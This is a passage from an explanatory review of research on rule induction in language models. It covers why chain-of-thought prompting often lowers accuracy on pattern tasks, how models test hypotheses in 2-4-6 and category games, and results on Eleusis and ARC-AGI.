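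### How large the gap is

Direct answering scored higher than chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting on every task, with averages of about 30% and 25%. The average gap was 5.1 points, or 20% in relative terms. CoT scored higher in only 16 of the 142 model-task pairings.

Zheng and colleagues also tried two more elaborate prompts, and both did worse than plain CoT. ReAct scored 8.0 points below direct answering, and *tree-of-thought* scored 9.6 points below. The tree-of-thought prompt here asked the model to imagine three experts reasoning together and dropping out when they notice a mistake.

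CoT hurt most on the four symbolic tasks (the first four in the table), where direct answering beat it by 42% in relative terms, compared with 10% on the four language tasks. Low scores exaggerate this contrast, because a gap of a few points is a large percentage of a low score. The average gap was 6.4 points on the symbolic tasks and 3.7 on the language tasks.

The same caution applies to the suggestion that reasoning hurts small models more. GPT-4o lost 5.3 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.9, but GPT-4o started from 39% and Llama from 16%.

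Some of the loss may come from formatting. Both prompts required the answer in JSON, and the CoT prompt required the reasoning inside it too, where one stray quotation mark or line break makes the whole reply invalid. A similar failure seems to have affected Mistral Small 3 with ReAct, which solved none of the 901 puzzles in 1D-ARC, compared with 47.5% when the model answered directly. Bad reasoning is unlikely to have ruined every answer, so the scoring program probably couldn't read them. Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since GPT-4o usually handles JSON well and still lost 5 points.

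The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on COGS and List Function, and the gap widened with more demonstrations. A gap in points would also widen if both scores rose in proportion, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning becomes a greater handicap. The widening does fit the InductionBench results, in which models that had to reason step by step did worse with more examples.

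### Filler before the answer

A chain of thought puts text between the demonstrations and the answer. To test whether this separation is harmful by itself, Zheng and colleagues had six models write irrelevant text before answering. The models either recited one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400, at about 3 tokens per number. This filler was 150 to 1,200 tokens long, while the models' ordinary reasoning was usually 150 to 500.

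Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

But on MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after reciting filler than after reasoning about the problem, even when the filler was longer. Separation can't explain that, so something in the content of the reasoning must also have hurt. Wei and colleagues found the opposite on word problems, where reasoning helped and a row of dots made little difference.

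In a second experiment, the researchers moved each model's written reasoning in front of the demonstrations and asked for a direct answer. The reasoning was still there for the model to read, but it no longer separated the demonstrations from the answer. Scores were well above those with ordinary CoT but below those for direct answering alone.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the distance between demonstrations and answer partly explains why written reasoning hurts performance. But before moving the reasoning, they had GPT-4o-mini remove any answer it already stated. A model that reads its own wrong answer is likely to repeat it, so part of the improvement may come from removing the answer. They could have separated the two effects by removing the answer but leaving the reasoning in place. The filler experiment has a similar weakness, because reciting a sonnet adds a second task as well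 as distance.

### Stating the rule and applying it

The next experiment tested six models separately on rule induction and rule execution, using List Function and MiniSCAN. Both tests asked for reasoning.

The models were consistently better at applying a rule than at inferring it from examples. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that chain-of-thought fails mainly because models can't work out the rule.

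The comparison puts induction at a slight disadvantage. On List Function, the models wrote the rule as a Python function, and a program ran it on all the available inputs. A function can fit all three demonstrations and still fail on the other inputs. The execution test doesn't have this ambiguity, because the prompt includes the rule.

If models reach chain-of-thought (CoT) answers by finding a rule and then applying it, their CoT accuracy should roughly match how often they can do both. It did on List Function. On MiniSCAN, the models passed tests of both steps on only 5.32% of items but answered 16.65% correctly with CoT, so at least two thirds of their correct answers came on items where they had failed one or both tests.

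Those tests were separate runs with different prompts, so a model might have found the right rule while answering and missed it when asked for the rule alone. But two published examples show a mismatch within a single reply. In the first, Llama 3.1 405B saw these demonstrations:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 | 41, 0, 89 |
| 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 | 22 |
| 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 | 53, 73 |

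In one task, the correct rule is to keep everything after the first zero. Llama wrote that the rule keeps numbers that come right after a larger one, and wrote a function to match. For the new list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, that function returns 89, 21, 53, 40. Llama's own answer was 53, 40, 93, which is correct but doesn't match the rule it had just stated.

In the second example, from MiniSCAN, Qwen2.5-72B misread a word that means "swap the two parts" as a word with its own translation. Its stated rule would have put that translation into the output, but its answer left the translation out and was correct. This example is less impressive because the input used only one ordinary word, repeated three times. Swapping identical words changes nothing, so the model only had to get the number of copies right.

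### Two routes to an answer

Zheng and colleagues explain these results with two processes. In the *explicit* process, the model writes down a rule and applies it. In the *implicit* process, it produces an answer from the demonstrations without stating a rule, as in direct answering. They propose that both contribute when a model writes a chain of thought. Direct answering avoids the written rule, which is often wrong and misleads the model, and the extra text, which weakens the implicit process.

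To estimate how much each route contributes, they took the items that a model got right with CoT and checked whether it stated the right rule in the induction test and whether it also got the item right when answering directly. Items with a wrong rule and a right direct answer were 7.5 times as common as items with a right rule and a wrong direct answer on List Function, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN.

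These ratios don't show which route produced the CoT answers. Suppose that, among the items a model got right with CoT, it also answered 60% correctly when asked directly and, independently, stated the right rule for 20%. Items with a right direct answer but a wrong rule would then make up 48% of the total (0.6 × 0.8), and items with a right rule but a wrong direct answer would make up 8% (0.2 × 0.4), a ratio of 6 to 1. A high ratio may therefore simply reflect that direct answers are right more often than stated rules are. In another 32% of items, both the rule and the direct answer would be wrong, a case the paper's three categories leave out.

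A stronger test would change the rule in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changed with it. Without such a test, the best evidence for an implicit route is mismatches like the one in the Llama example. The MIRAGE results offer some independent support.

The account would also help reconcile this study with *Patterns Over Principles*, in which reasoning usually helped models find rules. In that study, models had to state the rule as a function even when answering directly, and a CoT prompt raised GPT-4o's score on list tasks by 3.5 points. Zheng and colleagues took their list data from that study but asked for the output instead of the rule, and GPT-4o's score fell from 53.0% to 48.7% with CoT. The comparison is loose, because the earlier test used ten examples, one of them wrong, and the later one used three correct examples. DeepSeek-V3 improved with CoT in both.

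### Reasoning models on three of the tasks

Reasoning models can propose a rule, check it and try another, which should help them infer rules through written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, and compared them with ordinary models that answered directly. The first row below comes from their main experiment.

| | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
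|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, CoT prompt | 15.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| o1-mini | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

The researchers emphasise that the reasoning models did no better than direct answering, although they generated about 40 times as many tokens. This finding was useful to anyone paying for those tokens in early 2025.

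The two DeepSeek models are the closest match. Prompting V3 to reason cut its average score by more than half, but R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason, scored about the same as V3 did without reasoning. So writing a long text before the answer doesn't seem to lower scores inevitably, although the sonnet results might suggest that it does. The difference between R1 and V3's direct answers varied by task, with R1 scoring 6.5 points higher on RAVEN and 6.8 points lower on COGS.

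The other two models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, are weaker evidence because both are small compared with V3 and neither has its own direct-answer condition. The researchers report turning randomness off in all their experiments, which may have hurt QwQ as it hurt Qwen3.5 9B in the ComplexIF tests.

### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Zheng and colleagues used existing pattern datasets and found that models did worse with written reasoning. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tried to predict which tasks it would hurt. They picked six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words, and tested models on them with and without CoT.

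The task most like rule induction uses an *artificial grammar*, a small network of points joined by arrows, with each arrow labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a valid string. After seeing a number of valid strings, people can often tell new valid strings from invalid ones without being able to say how. In some studies, but not all, people did this worse when they were told to look for rules.

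Liu and colleagues generated 100 such grammars. For each one, a model received 15 valid strings and classified 44 new ones as valid or invalid. Half of the new strings were invalid because one letter had been changed, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
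| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Three smaller or older Llama models lost about 2 points each. The paper's headline figure is a drop of 36.3 points, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for o1-preview. That figure compares two different models on only 440 of the 4,400 problems, and those problems were easier for GPT-4o than the rest. If the 1,000-token limit for CoT answers also applied to o1-preview, its hidden reasoning may have used up the limit before it could answer. The 23-point drop for GPT-4o on the full set is better evidence.

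GPT-4o made a simple mistake when judging the string DGBDQC. It stated in its reasoning that all the valid strings had seven letters and rejected this one because it had six, but only six of the 15 valid strings had seven. A solver who looked at neighbouring letters would have found that every pair in the new string (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) also appears in the valid ones, which is good evidence that the string is valid.

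Telling GPT-4o to use letter pairs raised its CoT score only to 68.4%. Tree-of-thought did little better than plain CoT. On simpler grammars, CoT lowered scores by 12 to 17 points, except on the simplest, where GPT-4o scored 100% with or without it.

### A rule with exceptions

In another task, models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers", predicted the class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could instead memorise the class for each plate. The model got feedback after each guess and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had gone through it 15 times.

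GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 with CoT, and with CoT it often did not finish. CoT also raised the average from 2.3 to 6.4 passes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o's accuracy with CoT plateaued at about eight out of ten, the score that the imperfect rule gives. CoT did help on the first pass, before there were any answers to remember.

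In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the licence plate with a "plate type" of 0 or 1 that matched the class perfectly, so there was a simple rule without exceptions. GPT-4o found it in an average of 1.84 passes when answering directly, but with CoT it failed to reach a perfect score within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. This weakens the explanation that CoT did badly on the original task because the task penalised a preference for general rules over memorised answers, which is sensible in most situations.

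The failure disappeared when the prompt for the original task told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check whether the same one had appeared before. GPT-4o then got everything right on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without CoT. The model could therefore reason its way to the answer but didn't use the right approach without being told. However, those instructions give away the solution, so they are little help to someone who doesn't already know it.

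### Where the human parallel failed

The third task on which CoT hurt was recognising faces, which are hard to describe in words. In the original experiment, people who wrote a description of a robber's face picked the robber out 38% of the time, compared with 64% for those who didn't. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse with CoT, by 2 to 14 points, although the smallest drop could be due to chance.

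On the other three tasks, models didn't reliably share the human weakness:

- **Spotting contradictions:** People get worse at this after explaining how two inconsistent statements could both be true. GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94% with CoT on one set of statements, and Llama 3.1 70B from 56% to 82%. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 4 to 5 points on the same set.
- **Tilting glasses of water:** People judge the water level better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. CoT made no significant difference to any of the five models, which scored between 31% and 42%.
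- **Choosing a flat:** People chose worse after deliberating over 48 facts that they had seen for four seconds each. CoT mostly helped the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to knowledge, experience and abilities that only models or only people have. Models have read a great deal of formal logic, have never moved a glass, and can look back at every fact about a flat. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately. The water task provides little evidence about CoT because the models chose from four options and scored not far above chance.

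Three hits out of six is still better than choosing tasks at random, according to a resampling test. Liu and colleagues made 100,000 random draws of 50 comparisons each from 378 comparisons in Sprague and colleagues' study. None of these draws had as large an average loss from CoT as the 50 comparisons in their own study. But those 50 comparisons come from only six tasks, and several models failing on the same task are not independent evidence, so the test makes the method look more reliable than six tasks can show. The study also doesn't show how often CoT hurts in general, because the researchers chose tasks where they expected harm.

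### Better demonstrations and newer models

Neither study gave models worked examples of good reasoning on the pattern tasks. Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models such examples for puzzles that require translating a phrase after seeing a few translations from a little-known language. Nine of the ten models they tested did better without a CoT prompt than with one that only asked for step-by-step thinking, though three of the nine differences were under one point.

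Adding a worked translation from English to Spanish to the CoT prompt helped some models. Llama 3.1 405B scored 61.8% without CoT, 59.2% with the plain CoT prompt and 65.8% with the worked example, the best score in that comparison. GPT-3.5 rose from 25.7% without CoT to 38.6% with the worked example. Most of the other models got worse, so a good example of reasoning doesn't reliably help either.

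The comparison slightly favours answering without CoT, because Ramji and Ramji tried two versions of that prompt and reported the better score. The "without CoT" label is also doubtful for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which wrote out their reasoning even when not asked to, so for those two models the experiment compares two ways of eliciting reasoning.

The results on 2024 models are good evidence that asking an ordinary model to "reason first" could lower its performance on pattern tasks, but they are a poor guide to current reasoning models. No model in the main nine-task experiment solved more than 17.3% of the original ARC puzzles, while recent reasoning models solve most of them. R1 had already made up for the loss that the CoT prompt caused in V3.

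Thinking doesn't help newer models on every task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B on operations on individual characters, with zero, one or four demonstrations. With one demonstration, Qwen did better with thinking off. Gemma scored almost the same in both modes on four tasks where its scores were near the maximum. These tasks don't depend on finding a hidden rule, and a model near the maximum has little to gain from thinking, so the results don't show whether inferring a rule implicitly still works better than reasoning it out in writing. Rerunning the nine tasks on a current model whose thinking can be turned on and off would be a much better test, if the researchers also checked its visible answers for reasoning.

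## Testing a guess: the 2-4-6 task for language models

In the nine pattern tasks, researchers chose the examples. If a model can instead propose its own cases and learn whether each one fits the rule, it can find out which of several possible rules is right. But it also has to choose cases that could prove its guess wrong and decide when it has seen enough to answer.

### Wason's experiment and a correction

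In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 people that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other triples, wrote down their reasons, and heard whether each triple fitted. They could announce a rule at any time within 45 minutes and carry on if it was wrong. The rule was "any three rising numbers". Only six people got it right with their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually.

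Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, so the person becomes more confident in a rule that is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown the mistake. According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), those of Wason's participants whose first announced rule was right had tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that agreed with it. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

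Many psychologists took this as evidence of *confirmation bias*, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. A *positive test* uses a case that fits the current guess, and a *negative test* uses one that doesn't. But *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that either kind of test can refute a guess, depending on how the guess overlaps with the true rule.

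Suppose a hidden rule covers some of the whole numbers from 1 to 24. The opening example is 12, and the solver guesses "multiples of 4". Six of the numbers fit that guess and 18 don't.

| True rule | How the guess relates to it | Positive tests that refute the guess | Negative tests that refute the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | Too narrow | 0 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Multiples of 12 | Too broad | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
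| Multiples of 3 | Partly overlaps | 4 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Odd numbers | No overlap | 6 of 6 | 12 of 18 |
| Multiples of 4 | Identical | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

If the guess is "multiples of 4" and the rule is "even numbers", every multiple of 4 gets a yes. Trying 6 refutes the guess, because 6 fits the rule but not the guess. Trying 7 is also a negative test, but the answer is no, as the guess predicted. If the rule is "multiples of 12", trying 8 refutes the guess, and no negative test can. The "odd numbers" row can't occur here unless the solver ignores the opening example.

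When the guess and the rule partly overlap, a random positive test is twice as likely to refute this guess as a random negative one, so positive testing is often sensible. It fails in Wason's task because 2, 4, 6 suggests a narrow guess, such as numbers rising by two, and every triple that fits that guess also fits the actual rule of rising numbers, as in the first row of the table.

### Categories in place of numbers

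Language models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning, in FalsifyBench, released in June 2026. The answer is always "animal", "artifact", "body part", "food" or "plant". They took the three opening items from a narrower category than the answer, so that the natural first guess would be too narrow.

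A game lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, the model either proposes three new items and gives its current guess with reasons, or announces an answer. A referee then says whether all three items fit the rule, or whether the answer is right. A wrong answer uses up a turn, but the game continues.

In one game, the opening items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (an organ fish use to sense movement in water) and a third eye. GPT-5.2-Chat tried other sense organs, which fitted, and wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". It later tried heart, kidney and lung to test whether the category went beyond the senses. They fitted too, and on turn 7 the model correctly answered "anatomical body parts".

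Twelve models played the same 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75%, GPT-OSS-120B 68% and GLM-5 58%. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%, and the other non-reasoning models solved 33 to 35%. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, did worse than all of these, solving 21% and 12%.

Models that relied more on positive tests solved fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models. Positive tests made up 66 to 82% of the tests by non-reasoning models, but only 27% of those by GPT-5.2-Chat. The same pattern appeared within models. For example, about 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in games it solved, compared with 50% in games it failed.

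### What happened turn by turn

A negative test helps only if the answer contradicts the model's guess, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also checked which tests did. They had GPT-5-Mini, one of the 12 models tested, compare the guess stated on each turn with the true category and assign one of the five relations in the table above. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, as the researchers had intended.

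On average, 59% of GPT-OSS-20B's tests refuted its current guess, compared with 53% for GPT-OSS-120B, 27% for GPT-5-Nano and 18% for Llama 4 Maverick. This rate had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the share of positive tests. Much of this correlation follows from the task's design, since a positive test can't refute a guess that is too narrow. Refuting guesses often wasn't enough to win, since GPT-OSS-20B did so most often but solved fewer games than GPT-OSS-120B.

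Models' guesses more often overlapped only partly with the answer in failed games than in solved ones. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such guesses was 27 percentage points higher in failed games.

In one of its failures, for example, the opening items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, and the rule was "artifact", meaning a man-made object. By turn 14, the referee had accepted every set of man-made things, including "gear, spring, pulley" and "desk, sofa, lamp", and had rejected "rock, tree, river". "Man-made objects" fitted all these answers. The model had already announced "man-made components of engineered systems", but it never tried dropping "components of engineered systems". It had also announced "contains the letter 'o'", wrongly claiming that "chair", "car" and "computer" all contain one. On turn 19 it announced "countable nouns", which the rejection of "rock,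 tree, river" had already ruled out.

Nine of the model's 14 tests in that game were negative tests. The 14 tests provided enough evidence to find the answer, but the model did not use that evidence.

Strong models often made guesses about spelling or sound in the games they failed. At least one such guess appeared in 98% of GLM-5's failed games and 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's. Bertolazzi and colleagues associate these guesses with failure, but the guesses may be a result of failing. A failed game runs for all 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's successful games took 5.6 turns on average, so failed games leave more turns for an odd guess to appear. A model may also turn to spelling only after its better ideas have failed.

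### How much the design decides

The games are set up so that negative tests work better, and the prompt doesn't tell the model how the researchers chose the opening items. The link between positive tests and failure in these games therefore doesn't show that models test badly in general, and Bertolazzi and colleagues say that negative tests aren't always better. If the true category were usually narrower than the natural first guess, positive tests would be the ones to refute that guess, and the models might rank differently.

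Each model also judged its own games, through separate requests that didn't include the earlier turns. Wrong verdicts could mislead a model that was otherwise playing well, so a human annotator checked one test verdict and one answer verdict from each game. Most models were right 85 to 95% of the time.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of solving a game depend on several factors at once. Their formula predicts that a typical model would solve about 88% of games if all its tests were negative, 47% if half were, and 10% if none were. A referee error lowered the odds of success by about 12%, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

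This check could easily miss a real effect, because it covered at most two verdicts per game. If a referee is wrong 10% of the time, a game with ten verdicts has a 65% chance of containing at least one error. Many games that the regression counted as free of errors probably contained some, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. A comparison between models is more convincing, because MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano were broadly similar as referees but solved 35%, 58% and 12% of the games.

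The referee also labelled each test as positive or negative by judging what the player intended. The main finding depends on these labels, but the human check didn't cover them.

The advantage of reasoning models is harder to interpret because no model played both with and without reasoning, and the two groups differ in size and training. The poor results of GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B suggest that reasoning helps little when a model is otherwise too weak for the task.

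### The same models with thinking on and off

Jhaveri and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen3 models playing a version of Wason's original task. Each of 80 games starts with a triple that fits four rules, any of which may be the hidden one. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "all positive", "contains a prime" and "non-increasing". In each of 45 rounds, the model states a guess, tests a triple and is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule. It solves the game if any of its guesses is right, so it doesn't have to decide when to stop.

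They also used the *Blicket test*, which psychologists designed for children. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine according to a hidden rule, such as "all the blickets must be on it". In each of 192 games, the model has to identify both the blickets and the rule by trying different sets of objects.

| Task and model | Solved, thinking off | Solved, thinking on | Negative tests, thinking off | Negative tests, thinking on |
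|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules, Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Number rules, Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Number rules, Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |
| Blickets, Qwen3-8B | 11% | 32% | 26% | 31% |
| Blickets, Qwen3-14B | 25% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| Blickets, Qwen3-32B | 64% | 57% | 50% | 35% |

Thinking raised the number of games solved in five of the six comparisons, but it usually made the models run fewer negative tests. The paper's introduction says that recent reasoning models show less confirmation bias, but these results suggest the opposite. The gain must have come from something other than more negative testing, such as better guesses from the same answers.

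Some of the drop in negative tests may be due to how Jhaveri and colleagues counted them. A program counted a triple as a negative test if it did not fit the model's stated guess, whatever the model had intended. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models wrote fewer than ten tokens per turn in the number game, so they may often have mistakenly proposed triples that broke their own rule.

The only loss was Qwen3-32B's 7-point drop on the Blicket test, which is about 13 games and could be chance. There was a larger drop on the same test between Llama 3.3 70B, which solved 78% of the games, and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which solved 41%. That drop may also come from other effects of the extra training.

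The number game also shows that being able to run tests may help a model little. GPT-4o solved 11% of the games, always with its first guess, which it made before testing anything. None of its 45 tests led it to a right answer it didn't already have. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was right in only 9% of games, but it eventually solved 73%.

### Asking a model to seek refutation

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that help people with Wason's task. *Think-in-Opposites* instructs the model to pick a feature of the last example and test a triple with the opposite feature. *Dual-Goal* labels triples DAX if they fit the rule and MED if they don't, and instructs the model to find the rule for each group.

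| Average share of number games solved | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's abstract reports an average rise from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the results for models with thinking. Without thinking, Dual-Goal made the average worse. A prompt to look for counterexamples may not help a model much if it can't work one out before answering.

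The models with thinking usually ran more negative tests under the new prompts, but that can't explain every gain. QwQ-32B rose from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites, though its share of negative tests barely changed. It also used fewer tokens per turn, so longer reasoning doesn't explain its gain either.

The habit can also carry over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests the models had produced under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then removed the instruction from the prompt. The trained models solved more number games and Blicket games, although the instruction still worked better on the Blicket test. The researchers also gave the models contest mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. On AIME 2025, the share of problems Qwen3-8B eventually solved rose from 33% to 60%. The 32B model's gain, from 73% to 80%, wasn't statistically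 significant.

### Choosing good cases and learning from them

A model can fail because it chose uninformative tests or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) separated these causes by giving models tests that other models had chosen. In its benchmark, the model gets no opening example. It may test up to 30 triples against a hidden rule and then has one chance to state the rule as a Python function. A program compares that function with the true rule on more than 70,000 triples.

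Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of the time, found 14 of the 50 rules. Some models wasted many of their tests. DeepSeek-V2.5, for example, ran about 27 tests per rule, but around ten of those repeated earlier ones. The small reasoning model o1-mini found 13 rules using its own tests and 19 when given the tests and answers of a GPT-4o model. This suggests that o1-mini was better at interpreting evidence than at collecting it, but the difference is only six rules and comes from the best of many pairings.

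A much newer benchmark, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026), produced similar results. It gave eight models a series of decisions in fields such as finance and healthcare. Several numbers describe each case, and a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best. Before each batch of cases, a model can design its own cases, called *probes*, and see how well every action would do. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53. DeepSeek ran the most probes, averaging 113 to Gemini's 88.

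Normally, the software removes completed cases from the model's view and leaves only the model's own probes. When the completed cases stayed visible, scores rose by an average of 9.4 points. When models were required to run more probes, they ran over 50% more, but scores fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is choosing informative probes, though they acknowledge they didn't measure probe quality directly.

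Copying could also explain the 9.4 points. Completed cases come from the same source as the next ones, so a model could repeat the action that worked in a similar case without understanding the rule any better. The *MIRAGE* results suggest that models often answer this way. Giving a model another model's probes, as Banatt and colleagues did with tests, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

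In AdaExploreBench, the rule also changes partway through without warning. One of the relevant numbers stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third is reversed. Among the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance, scores fell by an average of 27 points in the next batch, and none fully recovered. In 36% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the model described the rule the same way before and after the change. Repeating an old probe is the useful test here, because it shows whether the answer is still the same. A given model tended to identify the change more accurately in episodes where it repeated more old probes.

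### Deciding when to answer

A model that gathers its own evidence also has to decide when to stop. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, tested this with Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. The model plays one card at a time from a hand of 12 and learns whether it fits a hidden rule, such as "colours must alternate". A round lasts up to 30 turns, and the score rewards early answers:

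score = (31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong answers

A model loses one point for each extra turn it waits and two points for a wrong answer. If its answer is right with probability p, it should therefore answer when p is greater than 2 × (1 − p), or when p is more than two-thirds.

The first version, from February 2026, covered 12 models, and an updated version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, covers 15. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds, more than any other model, but ranked fifth on points. On average, it announced the right rule 4.6 turns after finding it. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0.

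Most other models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, it was often right only about 20% of the time. The method probably exaggerates this somewhat, because it counts each turn separately. Most models finish a round soon after finding the right rule, but a model stuck on a wrong one can report high confidence in it for many turns.

One model, Gemini 3 Flash, played at two levels of reasoning effort. It scored about 13 on low effort, using 1,000 to 1,400 tokens per turn, and 14 on high effort, using more than 15,000 per turn after the first few turns. The limit was 16,384 tokens, so the model may have run out of tokens on some high-effort turns.

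Louapre didn't analyse which cards the models played, so the Eleusis results can't show whether the high success rates came from good experiments. Nobody has tested people on the same rounds either, so it is unclear whether 97% is better than a person would do with 30 turns.

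## Abstract puzzles and games without instructions: ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests of how well a solver can work out unfamiliar rules. In the first two, the solver sees a few examples and then gives an answer, as in the nine pattern tasks. The third is a set of games in which the solver learns by playing, as in Eleusis, except that nobody explains the controls or how to win. François Chollet introduced the first test in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, now runs all three and holds a yearly competition.

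### Grids with a hidden rule

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of grids, each with an input and an output, and a new input for which the solver must produce the output. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, which a language model usually receives as digits. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, invented for illustration, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
Pair 1              Pair 2              New input
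2 0 0     0 0 0     0 4 0     0 0 0     6 0 7
0 0 3  →  0 0 0     0 0 0  →  0 4 0     0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     2 0 3     0 1 0     0 1 0     5 0 0
```

The first pair fits the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row". It also fits "sort each column so that smaller numbers come first". The second pair contradicts both, because the 4 stops in the middle row, above the 1. A rule that explains both pairs is that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another cell. The answer is then:

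```
0 0 0
6 0 0
5 0 7
```

Puzzles like this require only what researchers call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and basic physics. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to others doesn't help.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same format, but the rules may have several steps or involve symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third test, people solve an average puzzle in about 30 seconds on the first test and 300 seconds on the second.

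### The jump in late 2024

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It is unlikely to have seen the answers, because the test set was 100 private puzzles (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

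This jump may not be due to reasoning alone, though it is often cited as evidence that reasoning helps models infer rules. It compares two different models, and OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, which would have made the format familiar. The best entry in the 2024 competition also beat GPT-4o without long written reasoning. It scored 53.5% with *test-time training*, which briefly trains the model on each new puzzle's examples before it answers.

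But a 70-point gain is too large to attribute to familiarity alone without evidence, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. CoT prompts lowered the ARC scores of ordinary models from 2024, so training a model to reason seems to add something that a prompt doesn't.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

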